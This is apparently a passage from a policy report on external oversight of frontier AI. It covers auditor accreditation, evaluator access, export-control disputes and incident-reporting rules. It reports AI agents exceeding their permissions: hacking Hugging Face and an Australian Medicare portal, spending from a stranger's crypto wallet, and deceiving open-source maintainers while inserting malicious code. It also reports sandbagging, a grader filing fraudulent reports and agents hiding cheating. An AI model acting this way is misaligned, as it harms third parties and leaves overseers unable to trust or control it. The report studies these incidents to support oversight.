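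The European Union then required surprise visits and made the certifiers qualify again under stricter rules. When those rules took effect in 2021, only about 20 certifiers had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old ones. Manufacturers couldn't get appointments, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028. Strict accreditation can therefore delay the audits it is supposed to improve, and AI starts with fewer qualified auditors than medical devices did.

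### What the law requires now

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and access to people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation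 and $3 million for later ones.

Under the act, the auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework and met the act's other disclosure duties, but doesn't decide whether the framework is good enough. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions don't assign anyone to assess the auditor's competence in advance. If a developer hires a weak auditor, the state's attorney general may find out only from the audit report.

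California is doing the reverse by setting up a system for approving auditors without requiring frontier audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The other law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check compliance with state law, and they may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Registration is weaker than accreditation because it mainly requires auditors to supply information and follow rules of conduct.

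OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The software trade association BSA called a California-only scheme premature but welcomed late amendments that removed a planned state commission on AI standards. Because of those amendments, California will approve auditors without writing the standard that Gadinis finds missing.

The European Union comes closer to requiring outside evaluation. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they searched and found nobody qualified.

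That second excuse is quite plausible. Nobody keeps an official count of organisations that could audit a frontier developer, but probably fewer than ten could lead an audit of a whole company. Gadinis reports that METR had a month with unreleased models at four laboratories in the spring of 2026. The British and American government institutes also test models before release, and developers' reports name a few specialists, such as Apollo Research on deception and SecureBio on biology. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier auditing as they define it did not yet exist. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that Illinois gave the field about a year and a half to build expertise, and a third of that time has passed.

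As of December 2026, no accreditation scheme specifically for frontier AI auditors is in operation. The closest is the scheme that accredited the certifier that issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### Accreditation under a treaty, an agency or a self-regulatory body

Under a treaty, each state would name a national accreditation body and promise to accept the auditors that the other states' bodies approve. This system could use the existing arrangements for accrediting laboratories and would need few international staff. But a state could appoint a lenient accreditor to protect its own developers. The treaty would therefore have to provide for visits by foreign accreditors and a way to suspend one country's accreditor without suspending the treaty.

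An agency could accredit auditors itself and keep a single list. If it removed an auditor for dishonesty, the auditor would lose its standing in every member state at once. The agency would have to hire people good enough to judge the auditors, and members would press it to approve their own nationals. It could avoid some of both problems by checking national accreditors instead, much as ICAO checks aviation authorities.

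A self-regulatory body could start soonest, and the developers' planned standards authority, SAFA, already intends to recognise auditors. But companies would then be deciding who may examine them. A board with a majority from outside the industry would reduce this conflict of interest, as would a government supervisor with power to overrule the board. An auditor that SAFA rejected might also sue the developers for an illegal boycott.

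### When two blocs refuse each other's auditors

American and Chinese accreditation bodies belong to the same arrangement for laboratories, so each formally accepts that the other can judge competence. The US communications regulator still voted in May 2025 to reject test laboratories that it considers under the control of foreign adversaries, and then moved against several with links to the Chinese state. A government could likewise distrust an AI accreditor that satisfies every technical requirement.

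Two blocs could each insist on auditing every developer that sells in their markets. If ten developers sold in both, they would need 20 audits a year instead of 10, and the extra audits would cost about $10 million in total at AVERI's estimate for AAL-2. Developers could easily afford that, but there may not be enough auditors. Each developer would also have to open its records to a team that its own government suspects of spying, and that government might forbid it. If it did, the developer would lose the foreign market unless the other bloc accepted its models unaudited.

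Mutual recognition is slow even between allies. In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but the United States did not accept inspectors from every member state until 2019. One-sided recognition is quicker, and an Illinois act offers a model. The act lets a developer comply by following a federal rule instead, provided the rule requires equivalent independent audits. A country could likewise accept foreign audits if they were equivalent to its own, and withdraw its acceptance if standards slipped.

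Rivals may do better with joint teams. Argentina and Brazil both once had secret nuclear programmes, and since 1991 they have run a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear plants. American and Chinese auditors could also work together, or both governments could accept auditors from a third country such as Singapore. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement, and perhaps security-cleared auditors from several jurisdictions. An American clearance would count against an auditor in China, so the two governments would probably have to agree on the auditors by name.

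## Getting access to the models

An accredited auditor can judge only what a developer lets it examine. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators usually get limited use of a model, little information about it, and only days to work. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

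### What each level of access can show

| What the examiner gets | Claims it can check | Claims it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | The product on sale refuses a given request | What the model can do once someone gets past its filters |
| Queries with safeguards off | The model lacks a dangerous ability, as far as the tester can draw it out | Nobody else could draw out more |
| Reasoning traces and internal activity | A model that failed a test was really trying | The written reasoning is complete and honest |
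| Weights | The model stays safe when someone retrains it | How the developer made it, and what other versions exist |
| Training records | The developer kept certain material out and stayed under a compute limit | Nothing happened off the record |
| Models used only inside the company | Staff aren't using something riskier than the public product | The developer has shown every version |

An examiner learns least from public queries, because they start only after release and the developer limits how many one customer can send. That limit matters when dangerous answers are rare. If *n* queries produce no dangerous answer, the examiner can be 95 percent sure only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 queries without a dangerous answer, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a product that handles 100 million similar requests a day would give about 30,000 dangerous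 answers.

With the safeguards off, the tester queries a version of the model that the developer hasn't trained to refuse, and the filters on questions and answers are disabled. This shows roughly what an attacker would get after defeating the safeguards. A low score is still hard to interpret, because the tester may have prompted the model poorly or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

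Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem, help to separate these cases. So does a look at the model's internal activity. Testers can also ask for the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a dangerous answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each a probability of 0.3. The probability of the whole answer is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about one in 170,000. A tester who only sampled answers would need about half a million tries to be 95 percent sure of seeing it once, whereas the probabilities reveal it in a single pass. The tester does have to know which answer to look for.

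Access to a model's weights allows the deepest tests. Testers can retrain the model, or alter its internal activity and observe the effects. These methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary questions missed, but the evidence comes from open models. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with this kind of full access.

Evaluators can learn things from training records that they cannot learn from testing, such as whether the developer really removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the data. But developers share little from these records. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given evaluators more than an outline of its training data, such as which sensitive topics it included and which sources it left out.

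Models used only inside a company are the biggest gap in access. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An examiner who arrives a week before release may be looking at a model that staff and their agents have used for months.

One kind of access can't fully replace another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a hidden trigger may be very hard to find from outside, even with the complete training data, and that extra documents help little if a team has no time to read them.

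### Why developers and governments refuse

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, so developers have good reason to keep the weights on their own machines. More limited access can also leak secrets. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and others used token probabilities to recover one layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

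The host state has its own national security reasons to limit access. A model with its safeguards off could help a thief carry out a cyberattack, and a transcript of a biology test may be dangerous to publish. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, whoever gets it first can start exploiting or fixing them before others do. A government will want its own agencies to have it first, even before allies.

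Fear of legal liability is a less respectable reason to refuse outside testing, but probably a common one. If an outside tester reports a danger in writing and the developer releases the model anyway, the report may help a victim prove in court that the developer knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against the test. The developer may also worry about its liability if the tester's copy of the model does harm.

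Charnock and colleagues think the security problems are mostly manageable with methods that other industries already use, and note that companies volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. Their argument is convincing for tests run on the developer's own servers, but much less so for handing over weights, since a leaked model can't be taken back.

### Secure rooms and managed access

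Most deep tests don't require the weights to leave the building. The tester can send instructions to the developer's server and receive only the results, or work on the premises under supervision. The developer can also limit how much data leaves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over an ordinary fast connection of a gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in just over two hours. If the testing room's connection carried only 100 kilobits per second, the amount that could leave in four weeks would be

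2.4 × 10⁶ seconds × 10⁵ bits = 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits,

about 3 percent of the model. That connection still carries some 12,000 characters a second, which is plenty for a few people reading answers but could be too slow for thousands of automated tests.

When testing runs on the developer's machines, the risk is instead that the developer quietly substitutes a safer model. A partial remedy is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that changes if any of them changes. The examiner records the fingerprint of the version tested and later checks that the version in use matches. But the examiner has to trust the machine that computes the fingerprint, so this works best on hardware that both sides have inspected. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer that even its owner can't read, might eventually make the computation trustworthy. Charnock and colleagues say that such privacy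 tools must become cheaper and less cumbersome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

Access can also be limited to "clean teams", which Brundage and colleagues describe as people who see confidential information but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions. Developers can give them temporary accounts, log everything they open and show each member only what their task requires. An international body would also have to limit what its inspectors may tell their own governments.

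The Chemical Weapons Convention offers the most useful model for rival states. Any party can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another party's territory, including a military one. Under "managed access", the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some of the buildings, which they pick at random. It can also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

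Managed access works because inspectors only need to know whether a plant makes a nerve agent, and they can learn that without the recipe for its legitimate product. The same approach would suit some questions about AI. An inspector could supply a list of banned documents, and a program on the developer's machine could search the training data and report only whether it found any. The developer could also show that a training run stayed below a compute limit without revealing the model's design.

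Managed access would work much less well for judging whether a model is dangerous, because an examiner often can't tell beforehand which details will matter. The convention's timetable wouldn't suit AI either. A state may wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Traces of a nerve agent can survive that long, but a developer could delete a model in minutes, so an AI agency would need developers to keep tamper-resistant logs from the start. And no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how managed access would work in a real dispute.

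### How the AI security institutes get in

The UK institute depends on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It has still found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Developers cooperate partly because they get expert testing and can fix the problems it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both the British and American institutes details of their safeguards for this testing. The United States also relies on consent, and in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

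Britain's government planned in 2024 to turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) supported establishing it in law but warned against making it a regulator, because developers would stop treating it as a trusted technical partner. The warning has some merit, since developers would probably share more with a partner than with a body that enforces rules against them. Parliament could separate the two roles by giving a different body, a regulator, the power to demand access and letting the institute carry out the tests.

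The European Union already has such a power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to help. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, including at least 20 business days for most tests. Depending on the risk and the type of test, evaluators should also get the model's standing instructions, its training data and past test results. After release, some outside evaluators must be able to study the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their reasoning traces.

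The code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues suggest that for a minor update, evaluators should at least be able to query the model with safeguards off. For a big jump in ability, they would also let evaluators retrain the model, see token probabilities and read a description of the developer's own test methods. They consider companies clearly able to provide this second package today. A regulator could adopt it fairly easily, and it would give developers and evaluators a more specific standard to discuss than "appropriate".

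The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as a network of safety institutes. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers tried the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model that they could run without asking for special access. A later exercise aimed to find out how to test AI agents, rather than to rank the models. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered two models and nine languages, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

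In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared methods make it easier for one country to accept another's results, but they don't give any institute the right to access a model. China isn't a member, so the network can't yet settle the hardest case, in which American and Chinese testers want to examine each other's models.

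### When Washington limits foreign access

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order came after officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the company then disabled them for everyone. It probably had little choice, because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

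*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026). Brian Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and National Security Council, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The UK institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so at least one foreign government had regained access.

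An order worded like this would also bar an international inspector, and perhaps a foreign citizen on an American auditor's staff. A treaty that grants access therefore needs a matching exemption in the host state's export law. Otherwise one law could require a developer to admit inspectors while another forbids it.

The White House remained involved in decisions about access after June. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

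In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

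The administration dropped the request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported, and access returned after 17 days. The interruption was longer than the whole period the institute had been given for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A host state could prevent a foreign test before release, without refusing it, by reviewing the model first and doing so slowly. An access agreement could avoid this by letting both reviews run at the same time or by setting a deadline for the host's review.

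The G7 countries have discussed a more orderly arrangement, a "trusted partners" scheme that leaders worked on at their June summit, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme could resemble earlier American rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with easier terms for 18 close partners. The Trump administration abandoned it that May. In 2024 the United States also exempted Australia and Britain from many of its licences for arms exports, nearly three years after the three countries announced their AUKUS defence pact.

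A list of trusted countries would protect friendly institutes from sudden orders, but it would not help China and might leave out Kenya, which belongs to the testing network. A list of trusted people would work better for an international agency. The host state could vet each inspector once, and the inspector would keep access even if relations between the host state and the inspector's home country got worse.

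### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company brought in the non-profit evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three published an open letter denying the allegations on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day. This chronology comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

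OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't say publicly what the researchers had shared.

Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, the three warn that the company's statements have made former colleagues afraid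 to speak freely, and they ask OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

The public facts fit either account. A company that invites an evaluator in may still have good reason to punish staff who share too much, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of critics. Even if OpenAI was right about these three, access may suffer because employees who can't tell what they are allowed to share will say less to the next examiner.

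An access agreement could draw that line beforehand. It would list what staff may share, name somebody who can rule on doubtful cases within a day, and let the examiner interview employees without a manager present. It would also have to forbid retaliation. American nuclear operators may not punish workers for giving safety information to the federal regulator, but that protection covers talking to a public authority. California's AI law likewise protects reports to certain officials and managers, so it would not cover reports to METR.

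### The UK institute's test of July 2026

Examiners can cause harm themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a UK cybersecurity test in which AI agents took actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived the people who ran it. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

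The institute had deliberately given the agents access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It ran the test 122 times on seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. These figures don't show how often either model would take unauthorised actions elsewhere, because the runs weren't fully independent and the institute had set up some of the tasks wrongly, which made them appear impossible to complete within the rules.

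Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is being tested. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss a bad result just because the model suspected a test.

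This implies that a tester has a duty to use containment that doesn't depend on the model behaving well, and to watch the test live. The institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm only on the fourth day, although staff then shut everything down within an hour. The institute also told GitHub, which hosted the project, and other affected parties. It published its findings and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. An accreditor could make all of this compulsory for anyone who tests agents with their safeguards off.

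Tighter controls could make a model look safer than it is, because an agent without internet access may fail at something a real attacker's agent could do. The institute also had to pause its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around the start of October (AI Security Institute, 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*). If an international body relied on a single tester, an accident like this could halt its examinations for two months.

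It's much less clear who would have paid if the code had got through. The tester ran the agent, but the developer built it and agreed to disable the filters. British hacking offences generally require a person to know that the access is unauthorised, so they don't easily cover a machine that acts without being told to. A negligence claim looks more promising, especially after July, since testers can no longer say that this was unforeseeable. The tester and the developer should agree in the access contract how they will share the cost. A small non-profit would also need insurance, or one test could bankrupt it.

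An international agency raises a harder problem, because states usually give such organisations immunity from lawsuits. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. When victims sued in New York, American courts dismissed the case because of the UN's immunity. If an AI agency will run dangerous tests, its founders should arrange a compensation fund and a tribunal that outsiders can use before the first test.

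### Open-weight models

Most of these difficulties disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Any institute can download them, run any test and repeat it years later on the same model. The developer can't limit the testing time, substitute another version or object to the findings in advance. In 2025 the American government's testing institute evaluated models from China's DeepSeek on its own servers, without needing an access agreement. This is an advantage for rivals who don't trust each other's inspectors.

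Even when a developer publishes a model's weights, the training data and records usually stay private, as do any stronger models the developer keeps for itself. Tests of an open model's safeguards are of little use because users can remove the safeguards, so the examiner has to find out what the model can do after someone has retrained it for a harmful purpose.

Once an open model's weights are published, the developer can't withdraw them if an examiner finds something dangerous. An overseer would therefore need to examine the model before publication. The developer could first offer it through its own servers for the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests, and publish the weights only after outside testers had tried retraining it. Open-model developers would lose a month to competitors, but only once per model, and afterwards anyone could check the testers' work.

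## Running an incident-reporting system

Examiners see a model for a few weeks at most, so an overseer learns what it does before or after that only if somebody reports it. In 2026 developers sometimes took months to notice what their own agents had done, and the Australian government learned of one breach only because the developer sent it an email.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

| Incident | When it happened | How outsiders learned of it |
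|---|---|---|
| An incident at RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby language | May | OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved |
| An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal | June | OpenAI emailed the agency in September, and the prime minister then told the public |
| OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | July | The victim and the developer both published accounts |
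| Unauthorised actions by agents in the UK institute's cyber test | July | The tester published a report |
| Four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached outsiders' real systems during tests | Reported by September | Anthropic reported them |
| The 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page | January to October | OpenAI published them |

The Hugging Face case has the best public record because Hugging Face, the victim, kept its own record of the incident. Stanciuc reports that the company's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, or about one every 25 seconds.

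*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 cases took place in May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. The company marked two of the four it added in October as critical. In one, an internal model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but the model went ahead. In the other critical case, a model looking up public data got into systems it had no permission to use. In a third case, on 26 June, a model found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to finish a task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

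Automated graders, the AI models that score other models' work, should have caught some of this behaviour. But the grader in the hospital case did not consistently flag the problem, and marked some of the model's answers correct and others incorrect. On 6 October another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

OpenAI started publishing cases systematically on 16 September, with six reports and a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The policy covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). The company also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

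These counts can't show which developer is safest. OpenAI found many of its cases by searching old records, and a developer that publishes nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them. A compulsory system would make the figures easier to compare only if every developer had to search its records in a similar way.

### What counts, who reports and when

Two American states have written the most specific rules for frontier developers. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

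1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

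A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The first three kinds require actual harm, so only the fourth can cover a near miss. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, instead distinguishes an AI incident, which has led to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly have done so. In 2025 it published a common reporting format with 29 items, seven of them compulsory for anyone who adopts it. Countries that used the format could compare their reports, but the OECD can't require anyone to file one.

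The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four definitions but shortens the deadline. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's attorney general has already set up a unit to enforce it (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

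| | California | New York | EU code of practice | OECD format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Incidents and hazards |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that one happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | When it learns that its model was involved | No clock |
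| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Whoever adopts the format |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

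Both states also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European penalties come from the AI Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code specifies the deadlines in days. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million.

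Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must report incidents, but in both states only those with over $500 million in annual revenue face the penalty for missing a report. Members of the public may also report incidents, though the state offices don't have to review their reports. A company that runs agents built on another company's model has no duty to report under either act, even though it may be the first to see them misbehave. An international rule could require such companies to tell the developer about incidents, and require the developer to report the serious ones.

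New York's reporting deadline is better than California's because a developer can't postpone it by delaying a formal conclusion that an incident has occurred. Even 72 hours is long, though, because an agent working at the pace of the Hugging Face attack could take about 10,600 more actions in that time. Neither deadline starts to run until someone at the company notices the incident, and neither act requires developers to check their agents' logs within a set time.

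### The Medicare breach under each rule

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia publishes its statistics. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from another Australian health body, the agent hacked into the Medicare statistics portal. It took public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's program files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

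Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds the contacts of 15 and 22 September, citing the Guardian. The dates are in Australian time, so the breach is dated 19 June rather than 18 June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
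| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and notify Australia's cyber intelligence agency |
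| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber officials have been told |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to report it. If each rule had applied to the case, and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, the results would have been:

| Rule | Does the breach meet the definition? | Deadline | OpenAI's email |
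|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | 27 August | 14 days late |
| New York | No | 15 August | 26 days late |
| EU code | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 days late |
| OECD | Yes, at least as a hazard | None | Never late |

OpenAI would never have had to report the breach of Australia's server to California or New York, because it falls outside both states' definitions of a reportable incident. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and the published accounts describe an agent that attacked the server without deceiving OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting the definitions. Bengio told the Security Council that the agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating, which might count as deceiving the developer. If so, the attack would be reportable because of that deception, regardless of the harm to Hugging Face.

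Under the EU code, when the deadline starts running matters more. A five-day limit that ran from the breach would have expired on 24 June, but OpenAI could hardly have reported a breach it hadn't noticed. A fairer rule would give developers a fixed time to review their agents' logs. With 30 days for the review and 72 hours for the report, Australia would have heard by 22 July, fifty days before it did. OpenAI might also have argued that the AI Act doesn't cover a model it had kept off the European market.

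In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for how it responded. It had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An unfinished investigation is a poor excuse for delay under the two state laws, because developers may file a short report first and amend it later.

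Australia caused some of the delay itself. Even if the email had been sent sooner, it would have gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An international system would need one contact in each member state who answers at any hour, and developers would need to know who that is.

### Telling other governments

A report filed in California might never have reached the Australian government. California's act lets officials pass reports to the governor, the state legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", which could be read to include foreign ones. Neither state requires the developer to warn the victim of an attack. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*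 (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel to other American states. Sharing reports between countries is harder because a report may embarrass the country that shares it or expose its companies to legal action abroad.

Nuclear safety has had a treaty on reporting accidents since 1986. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April that year, the Soviet Union made no public announcement for almost three days, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, of an accident whose release may cross a border and affect their safety. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and the state that had the accident first judges whether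 it could affect other states.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. A large international study published in 2019 traced it to the southern Urals and pointed to Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. No state had reported an accident, and Russia denied that one had happened at Mayak. An admission would have drawn attention to a site with a military history and an earlier disaster. Russia could also argue that it had nothing to notify, because the levels abroad were too low to harm anyone. Other countries could still detect the ruthenium themselves, whereas an AI agent may leave traces only in the victim's logs and the developer's, and Services Australia had not noticed its own breach.

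The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005, are stricter. A government has 48 hours to assess a worrying disease event, and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if the event may be an international emergency. An event qualifies if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. An AI overseer could use a similar test, which would cover more near misses than California's definition and be quicker to apply.

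The regulations also let the WHO act on information from other sources and ask the government concerned to verify it. That power proved useful on 31 December 2019, when the WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice by the city's health commission rather than a formal notification by China. An AI overseer with the same power could open an inquiry when a victim or a researcher reported an incident.

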